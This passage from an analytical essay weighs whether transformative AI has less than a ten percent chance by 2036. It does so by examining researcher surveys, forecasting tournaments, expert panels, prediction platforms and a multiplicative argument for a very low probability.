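| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025, 2061 | 20–25% | 2036, 2138 | 10% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029, 2060 | about 20% | 2050, 2164 | about 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027, 2047 | about 30% | 2037, 2116 | about 9% |

Most of the 2036 figures are interpolations between published dates. In the 2023 survey, the occupation forecast reached 10% in 2037, just after the deadline in Karnofsky's claim, and the task forecast reached 10% in 2027.

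Grace and colleagues calculated these dates from three points per respondent, each pairing a year with a probability, such as a 10% chance within five years. They fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average probability that AI can do every task reaches 50% in 2047.

### Tasks and occupations

In all three surveys, respondents put the 50% date for full automation more than 60 years after the 50% date for HLMI. This gap is odd. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore be feasible at about the same time as HLMI.

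Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held about the same views on average. With 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of 69 years, so something about the questions must have changed the answers.

Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the task and occupation questions differed, but they point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and say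 when that would happen.

Thinking about the last occupation seems a likely cause, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Forecasts depend heavily on the last few tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), conducted at three AI conferences in 2018, found a median forecast of 25 years for an even chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks, but 50 years for 99%. If picturing the hardest job is the cause, the occupation answers involved more thought, which is a reason to take the lower figure seriously.

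Another result from the 2023 survey is closer to the task forecast. Respondents estimated how far their area of AI had moved towards human-level ability while they worked in it. Extending that progress at a constant speed gives a median of 19 years, or 2042, and most respondents thought progress had been accelerating. But half the areas of AI could reach human level long before machines can do every task, so this result doesn't settle which forecast to trust.

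Readers usually see only the earlier of the two forecasts, the one for tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two forecasts, and six of those gave only the task forecast. Karnofsky's 2021 table also used the task forecast, from the 2016 survey.

### Asking for a date or a probability

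The surveys also randomly assigned respondents to one of two answer formats. Half gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years for tasks, and within 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations. Each person used the same format throughout, to avoid confusion.

AI researchers tend to expect AI sooner when surveys ask them for dates rather than probabilities. In 2023, those who gave dates put, on average, a 50% chance on AI being able to do every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities. Both groups were describing the same kind of belief, so the form of the question alone doubled the number of years forecast.

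It also affects the 2036 figures. Among people who gave probabilities, the average chance of machines doing every task was 18% within ten years and 35% within 20, which implies about 23% by 2036. That is lower than the combined 30% but still well above ten percent.

For occupations, the averages were 6% within ten years and 12% within 20, or about 8% by 2036. Since the two halves together give about 9%, the people who gave dates must have averaged a little over 10%. This rough calculation suggests that asking only for dates would have put even the occupation forecast above 10%.

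### Respondents below ten percent

Many respondents gave probabilities far below these averages. Grace and colleagues did not publish the share who gave less than 10% for 2036, but Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers puts limits on that share. Among people who gave probabilities for every task, the median answer for 2033 was 10%, so at most half were below 10% for 2033, and no more than half can have been below 10% for 2036. At least 15% of respondents gave 4% or less for 2043, so they must also have been below 10% for 2036.

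The share is therefore between 15% and 50% for the task question and, by the same reasoning, between 50% and 85% for the occupation question. The answers from people who gave dates give the same limits.

Answers to the question about occupations were more skewed than answers to the one about tasks. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of full automation within 20 years, but a minority gave much higher answers, which raised the average to 12%. Most researchers asked about occupations put the probability below ten percent, while at least half of those asked about tasks put it at ten percent or higher.

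Averaging also hides how confident the sceptics are. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters answer 1% and 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the first answers 0.1% instead, the average barely changes, to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the same change lowers the result from about 3.2% to 1.0%. That method fails on the survey data because many people answered 0% or 100%, and one such answer can determine the whole result. When he replaced extreme answers with milder ones, the method roughly matched the ordinary average only if he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every probability above 90% to 90%, which he considered an extreme adjustment.

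The survey result can be above or below 10% depending on whether one takes the mean or the median of the answers. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight and took the median probability for each year, which reached 20% in 2048. A straight line from zero in 2023 would give just over 10% by 2036. The median curve rises slowly at first, so the actual figure is probably below 10%. The mean of the same answers for 2036 is about 20%.

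He had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and the mean seems better for an unlikely event with large consequences. A median of 2% would stay at 2% even if nearly half the respondents became certain that full automation was coming. The fitted curves matter much less than the choice between median and mean. More than 15% of them matched a respondent's answers extremely badly, but more flexible curves hardly changed the overall forecast.

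### Who answered, and how carefully

Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 did not respond, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. To reduce this risk, the team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and sent everyone several reminders. They also compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women, people in industry and highly cited researchers were each underrepresented by about a third. People in Asia were slightly underrepresented. Respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others, so correcting for that underrepresentation would make the forecast earlier.

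Only a very large bias would push the task forecast below ten percent. With a 15% response rate and an average of 30% among respondents, non-respondents would have to average about 6.5% to bring the overall average down to ten percent. The occupation forecast is so close to ten percent that even a small bias could determine which side it falls on. Selection can affect such results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that forecasts differed significantly between the three conferences they surveyed.

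AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, answers several criticisms of the survey. The survey deliberately showed most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, which some critics mistook for many people skipping questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace also argues that people with a strong interest in AI risk cannot have driven the results, because only about 10% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

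This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it weakens the respondents' claim to expertise. Only 7.6% of them had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive. The whole survey took an estimated 16 minutes, including questions about risks, safety research and other milestones, which means that few respondents could have spent more than a minute or two on the date. They know a lot about AI, but most were making a quick guess about a question they had not studied.

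In 2023, 206 people also gave at least one incoherent set of probabilities, in which an event became less likely as the deadline got later. Grace and colleagues removed these answers and others that suggested the same misunderstanding, less than 4% of the total. This is a reasonable way to clean the data, but it can't detect careless answers that are coherent.

The authors acknowledge that the effects of question wording count against the forecasts' accuracy, and that such varied answers can't all be close to the truth, but say that an average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. Grace adds in the *FAQ* that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and that many informed guesses are often better than one person's unstated guess.

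### Checking the earlier forecasts

Unlike many long-range forecasts, the surveys also cover nearer milestones, so some of their predictions can already be checked. Levermore (2023) checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry and writing simple computer code. He judged that AI had met ten of them by February 2023, while the median forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. They would have scored worse if every date had been 1.5 times as far away or 1.5 times as close.

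Levermore scored only the people who gave dates, so his result is mild evidence for the form of question that produces earlier forecasts. But his judgements were partly subjective, and he warned that accuracy over six years may not carry over to longer periods.

The overall score also combines forecasts that were too early with forecasts that were too late. Respondents gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well as a shop worker within five and a half years, and Levermore judged that this had not happened. They were too cautious about mathematics. The median forecast in 2016 did not give AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for young mathematicians, until 2051. Grace and colleagues note that by July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest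 for school students.

The direction of these errors matters because HLMI and full automation both require machines to do physical work. Slow progress in robotics could delay both for years after AI can do most scientific research, and that research ability would be enough to meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

### Bringing the 2023 answers up to date

Neither HLMI nor full automation has arrived since the 2023 survey. If respondents put about 8 of the 30 percentage points for HLMI before the end of 2026, the chance for the following decade is (30 − 8) ÷ 92, or about 24%. For full automation, with about 2 of the 9 points before that date, it is about 7%. These calculations leave out AI's progress since 2023, which would probably lead many respondents to raise their answers.

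Researchers' views can change quickly. The 50% date for every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. Their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Grace's team surveyed researchers again in 2024, but the results were still listed as "coming soon" in October 2025. Panels that include economists and superforecasters have given more recent answers.

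A sceptic can also accept the task forecast but doubt that the world will change much by 2036. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The task forecast gives roughly a 25% chance of HLMI by the end of 2034. Multiplying that by 20% gives about a 5% chance of a dramatic speed-up by the end of 2036, or slightly more because HLMI could arrive earlier and leave more time for the speed-up. This estimate assumes that the speed-up cannot begin until machines can do every human task, including physical ones such as wiring a house.

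## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

Tournament organisers ask people to spend much longer on a forecast than the AI researchers in those surveys did, explain their reasoning and read other people's. They recruit both experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters have given some of the lowest probabilities of advanced AI by the mid-2030s, so their forecasts are an obvious place to look for a credible figure below ten percent.

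### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts assessed threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The tournament had four stages. Participants revised their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for good written explanations of their forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers.

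For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The figures for 2036 are interpolations.

| Group | People | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
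| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 3–7% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 8–16% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 16–20% | 46% | 87% |

For the superforecasters, a straight line between 2030 and 2050 gives:

1 + (6 ÷ 20) × (20.5 − 1) = 6.85%

As with the compute model, straight-line interpolation probably gives too high a figure. Interpolating the log odds gives 2.6%. Both figures are clearly below ten percent.

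Participants also estimated when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell whether it was a person. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 5% chance by 2035, which is consistent with their answers about Bostrom. The experts' median was 2046, with a 5% chance by 2029. Together, the experts' two figures imply a chance of roughly 24% by 2036.

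Some participants experienced less debate than the tournament's design suggests. In a comment on Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one participant recalled "barely any arguing" in their subgroup and thought most superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in any depth. The spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question still fell by 42%, while the spread among the five AI experts tripled.

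### The follow-up survey

After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered more direct questions in a survey. Their median probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation, was 13%. Their median for TAI, defined by growth above 15% in a year, was 3.8%.

Taken at face value, these answers put both events below ten percent by 2036. The event given a 3.8% chance by 2070 can't have a higher chance by 2036. AGI would reach 10% by 2036 only if more than three quarters of its 13% probability fell in the first 14 of the 48 years.

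The answers are not very consistent, though. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' median forecasts of when Bostrom will recognise AGI gives about 42% for AGI by 2070, three times their direct answer. The definitions differ, but it is hard to see why Bostrom would recognise AGI so much sooner than the survey's definition would be met. As Hadshar points out, the superforecasters also gave 3.8% for growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% for the same growth by 2100, which no coherent forecaster could do. The 23 AI experts did worse, with medians of 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

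The survey offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion with teammates, so people may have answered quickly. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and ChatGPT came out during the first month. The answers can change by a factor of three with the wording, so they can show that superforecasters were sceptical, but they are too imprecise to establish whether their probability for 2036 was 4% or 12%.

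### How the tournament's AI forecasts fared

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results of four AI tests with the probabilities each group had given them.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
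| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. They predicted 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts on that subject predicted 0.60 million.

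The four tests are not independent, because better language models improved all four scores. If they were independent, these results would favour the AI experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If the four count as a single surprise of average size, the ratio is about 3 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then give the AI experts three quarters of the weight, and the weighted average of the straight-line figures of 20% and 7% would be about 17% for AGI by 2036.

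That calculation assumes that people who were right about benchmarks are more reliable about AGI, and the tournament provides no support for this. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks. But if the benchmark results are ignored, the two groups get equal weight and the estimate is about 13%. It falls below ten percent only if the superforecasters get more than three quarters of the weight. That weighting is defensible because the other group had just five AI experts, but the record since 2022 does not favour it.

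Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit trend extrapolation, so this only mildly supports using AI performance trends to forecast the 2030s.

### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than the AI researchers in Grace's surveys did. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

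Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecasts put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

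Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough probability for 2039:

0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

This is only an approximation, because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the products. An example with three invented experts shows how large the error can be.

| Expert | AGI by 2100 | Chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes | AGI by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
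| C | 95% | 25% | 24% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 9% |

The product of the medians is 20%, but the median expert gives AGI only a 9% chance by 2039. The two figures would match if the experts who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner, because the same expert would then be the median in both columns. That pattern seems plausible for real experts, so 20% is probably close to their actual median.

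How much of the 20% falls by the end of 2036 depends on how the yearly chance changes over time. A constant yearly chance from May 2026 would give about 16% by then, and one that started at zero and rose steadily would give about 12%. For the figure to be below 10%, more than half of the probability would have to fall between 2037 and 2039, at over 3.3 percentage points a year. The panel's later dates imply only about 1.8 points a year in the 2040s, so an expert whose forecast followed that pattern would need a specific reason to expect AGI in those three years.

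The panel also answered a question much closer to Karnofsky's definition of TAI. The question used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would be at level 10, which makes a 35% chance of something at least comparable to the agricultural revolution. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%.

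For the experts' probability to be below ten percent in 2036, more than 25 of those 35 points would have to come from the last four years. However, the scale is loose, because Murphy and colleagues also give the printing press as an example of level 9, and many people would not count AI with a comparable impact as TAI.

Forecasts have risen since the panel began. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about the scale in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average expected level rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 20.5% for AGI by 2050, while superforecasters' 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047. The events and groups are not identical, but anyone who cites superforecasters for a low probability should use their current forecasts.

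### The dispute over asking what the panel will say

A question about what the panel will agree on has a clear answer, so the institute can score forecasts without deciding for itself whether AGI exists. But respondents must forecast the panel's judgement as well as the technology.

The dispute began with a question in the first survey, in 2025, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panel members would choose each description as the best match. The institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning the election. Bouchard also thought even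 the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which could have pushed answers upwards.

Another critic, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that asking for the probability of a majority verdict would not fully solve the problem. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time, and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time when progress is slower. They should then give a 36% chance that the panel will declare rapid progress:

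0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

The institute corrected its wording. Its researchers defended the general approach because it lets them reward accuracy and because they trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. One added that the criticism did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and titotal suspected that many others had too, which seems likely because the question was three and a half pages long.

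The 2026 question about AGI is about the probability of a majority verdict, so Bouchard's objection about vote shares doesn't apply to it, but titotal's calculation does. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2036, and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time and announce it wrongly 10% of the time, should answer 14%. The answer can also be lower than the person's probability of AGI, because experts may take years to agree. Someone who gives AGI a 15% chance by 2036, but only a 50% chance that the panel would have agreed by then and a 2% chance of a false announcement, should answer about 9%. Either effect can move an answer across the ten percent line, so the panel's 12–16% can't by itself show whether the probability of AGI is above or below ten percent. The institute could fix this by also asking for each person's own probability of AGI, as titotal proposed.

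### The Millennium Prize forecast

The panel has little track record yet, but events have already tested one of its boldest questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from August and September 2025 on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved in 25 years. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

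A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

The official score may still be unclear. If the question requires an award, "no" could be the correct answer for 2027, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Several respondents gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because of this rule. But the mathematics was done far earlier than the median expert expected.

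One event happening after forecasters gave it a 10% chance is weak evidence of poor judgement, since such events should happen a tenth of the time. The reasons for the low forecasts are more informative. Many sceptical respondents argued that these problems needed deep creativity that current language models could not provide, and some thought they required entirely new kinds of AI system. Optimists cited a report that Google DeepMind was close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and pointed out that mathematical answers can be checked. The result should matter to anyone who doubts AGI by 2036 because language models lack creativity, but much less to a sceptic whose doubts concern messy work, where answers can't be checked automatically.

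The panel has been too cautious about other AI results as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025, AI progress on benchmarks had outpaced most panel members' near-term expectations. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR measured a three-hour horizon in May. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or less than ten months even at the slower historical rate of one doubling every seven months.

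### Good Judgment and Samotsvety

Two other groups of skilled forecasters considered AGI within months of the 2022 tournament, and came to very different conclusions.

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, produced the lower forecast in a project that Open Philanthropy funded. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform. The medians of their final answers, in May 2023, were a 12% chance of AGI by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Spreading the 12% evenly over the period to 2043 gives about 8% by the end of 2036. That figure would reach 10% only if five sixths of the 12% fell in the first two thirds of the period.

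However, forecasters in the same project gave an 80% chance that by 2070 it would be feasible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and understand their strategic situation. If that probability were spread evenly over the years to 2070, the chance by 2036 would be about 23%. Carlsmith, whose report on AI risk the project examined, accepted that the two thresholds differ but questioned whether the difference justified such a large gap. He was also unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions when their written arguments didn't persuade him. Still, he became somewhat more sceptical of his own higher estimates of risk.

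The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) was much less sceptical. Eight of its members gave AGI an average probability of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which implies about 41% by 2036. The lowest individual forecast for 2030 was 20%. Their average dates suggest a chance of about 10% by the end of 2026. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance for the following decade is about 34%.

The forecast defined AGI as a system that can pass a demanding Turing test against a person who has better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts. Forecasters were asked to follow the spirit of that definition, since judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had become economically important. That instruction makes the forecast more relevant to transformative AI but harder to score.

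Samotsvety acknowledged that most of its good record comes from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, and that members who find AI important may have been keener to take part. Its estimate was also unstable, rising from a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042 to the roughly 50% implied by its January 2023 figures. Members explained that they had spent more time with current AI systems and now relied more on thinking through progress year by year, although some still gave substantial weight to base rates. Epoch AI nevertheless gave Samotsvety 40% of the weight in a 2023 comparison of judgement-based forecasts, more than any other source.

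Forecasters with impressive short-range records can therefore have very different views of AGI. Different definitions explain some of the gap between 8% and 41%, but probably not most of it. Good Judgment's figure is a coherent forecast below ten percent, made by skilled people who gave reasons. But it is more than three years old, and superforecasters on the 2026 panel are far less sceptical.

### Metaculus

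Metaculus, where anyone can take part, now has one of the shortest timelines. On 26 October 2026, its median forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so the probability of such a system by the end of 2036 was slightly above 75%.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | By the end of 2036 |
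|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 3–7% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | about 41% |
| Good Judgment | May 2023 | AGI | about 8% |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 12–16% |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | AI passes a fixed set of tests | just over 75% |

The event Metaculus forecasts is easier to recognise than AGI under most definitions, but a system could pass a fixed set of tests and still be unable to do an ordinary job for weeks without help. A sceptic can accept the Metaculus forecast and still put TAI below ten percent by giving such a system less than a 13% chance of transforming the world by 2036. That position is harder to defend if the system arrives in 2030 than if it arrives in 2035.

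Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and many probably have a particular interest in AI. Some of the forecasts also seem out of date. The site's median for a weaker form of general AI was September 2027, but a quarter of the probability fell before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may think that an existing system meets the conditions but hasn't been confirmed yet, while others may not have updated their answers.

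The site's median date for the stronger form of general AI has also moved about ten years earlier in four years. Hadshar records that it was 2040 in October 2022. This shift could be a reasonable response to surprising progress, but it is also a reason not to treat the current 75% as precise, since the site would have given a very different figure four years ago.

### Forecasts of economic growth

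The same communities are much more cautious about economic growth. In June and July 2026, the panel forecast growth in advanced economies in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert expected 5% a year, more than double the recent rate, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

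Growth above 30% must be less likely than that, and the forecast already assumes rapid AI progress and allows 24 years for its effects. Unless the experts expect explosive growth to start and end before 2050, their probability of it by 2036 is well below ten percent. Unlike the tournament's 3.8%, this forecast is recent and comes from people who have seen what current AI systems can do.

Even on Metaculus, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. Only 35 people answered, so the figures are rough. A smaller group of 28 forecast that about 40% of Americans would have jobs by then, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. World growth of 7% a year would be far from explosive, but if a third of American jobs disappeared at the same time, many people would still call the result transformative.

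## Argued cases for a low probability

The lowest published probabilities of advanced AI, some far below one percent, come from individuals who argue for them in essays. Other writers expect advanced AI decades later than most forecasters do, although several still give it much more than a ten percent chance by the mid-2030s.

### Ten conditions multiplied together

In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued for 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in several forecasting tournaments. They listed ten things that must all happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones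 had happened.

| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
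| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

By their demanding definition, transformative AGI must do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and companies must have deployed it on a large scale before January 2043. An AI that was as intelligent as a person and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it were too expensive to run widely. They considered transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

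For ten conditions to multiply to 10%, their geometric mean has to be 0.1^(1/10), or about 79%. Here it is 58%. Making any single condition certain isn't enough, since even raising the lowest from 16% to 100% brings the total to only 2.5%. A critic has to be certain of all of the first three conditions to get just above 10%. The figure for 2036 must be lower still, because the deadline is six years earlier.

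### Whether the multiplication is fair

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and they considered two ways the method could mislead.

One way to underestimate the chance of meeting several conditions is to estimate each on its own, ignoring the ones already met. Suppose five technical conditions each have a 50% chance. If they are unrelated, the chance of meeting all five is 3%. But suppose the research is equally likely to be easy, which gives each condition an 80% chance, or hard, which gives each a 20% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of meeting all five is 16%. A careful forecaster would give the first condition 50%, the second 68%, the third 76% and the last two about 80%, because each success is evidence that the research is easy.

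They replied that they had conditioned their estimates in this way. They assumed that a world on course for transformative AGI would have much cheaper chips and would build factories and power stations far faster than today, but would also face higher risks of regulation and war.

This seems true of some of their estimates and doubtful for others. They started from a rate of one depression every 200 years, or about 10% over 20 years, and assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. That rate comes from ordinary history, but a world close to automating nearly all work would hardly have an ordinary economy. Their estimate for war relies partly on Taiwan making most of the world's AI chips, but an earlier condition already assumes a huge expansion of chip production, and some of the new factories would probably be outside Taiwan.

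The second possible mistake is leaving out alternative routes to AGI. They answered that their steps were generic, and that their one firm technical assumption was that AGI will run on ordinary transistors made in very expensive factories. They also allowed that efficient software might reduce the number of chips required.

But other conditions can substitute for one another too. A very capable AI could manage with clumsier robots, and a system that learns slowly could learn a job once and then be copied. The list also includes five kinds of event that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up, such as a race between governments or an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AGI arrives by a route the list omits, the total rises from 0.4% to about 5.4%. A figure as low as 0.4% is credible only if the forecaster is almost certain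 that the list is complete.

### The cost of running an AGI

The 16% estimate for running costs lowers the total more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of about 100 within 15 years. An AGI would therefore have to run on about a thousandth of the computation they attributed to the brain.

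They were 80% confident that an AGI's needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that an AGI would need no more than a thousandth of what the brain needs is about 17%, close to their figure.

Cotra's estimate for the brain, 10^15 operations a second, is 100,000 to a million times lower. Using this estimate in the same calculation raises the chance from 17% to about 79%, and the final probability to 2%.

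Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's higher estimate fits badly with what AI systems already do. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips performed about 4 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2024. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, that equals only 4 to 40 human brains, yet the AI industry was probably already earning more than $10 billion a year. By Cotra's figure, the same computing power equals about 4 million brains.

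Evidence on prices supports the same conclusion. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cites a Redwood Research analysis which found that AI systems complete METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. AI has therefore met the cost condition for well-specified software work, though not for most other jobs.

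| Changes to the estimates | Result by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Running cost raised to 79% | 2.0% |
| First three conditions raised to 90% each | 7.6% |
| The same, without requiring robots or a massive expansion of chips and power | 27% |

The last row is closer to Karnofsky's PASTA, since AI could automate most scientific research without a robot in every workplace or enough chips to replace most workers. If the yearly chance were constant from the end of 2026, a 27% chance by 2043 would mean about 18% by the end of 2036.

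The framework does well on several of the credibility tests because it names an event and anyone can change its inputs. Even with generous updates, it still supports a probability below ten percent that cheap machines will do nearly all human work by 2036. That is much harder to achieve than transformative AI, so the 0.4% shouldn't be cited as an estimate for transformative AI.

### A late median can hide a high near-term probability

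Forecasters who are often called sceptics because their median date is late may still give transformative AI more than a ten percent chance of arriving in the next ten years. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median 20 years away implies a 29 percent chance in the first ten, and the median has to be about 66 years away before that chance falls below ten percent. Forecasters whose yearly chance rises over time can have a median earlier than 66 years away and still be below ten percent, but they need a reason to put so little probability on the early years.

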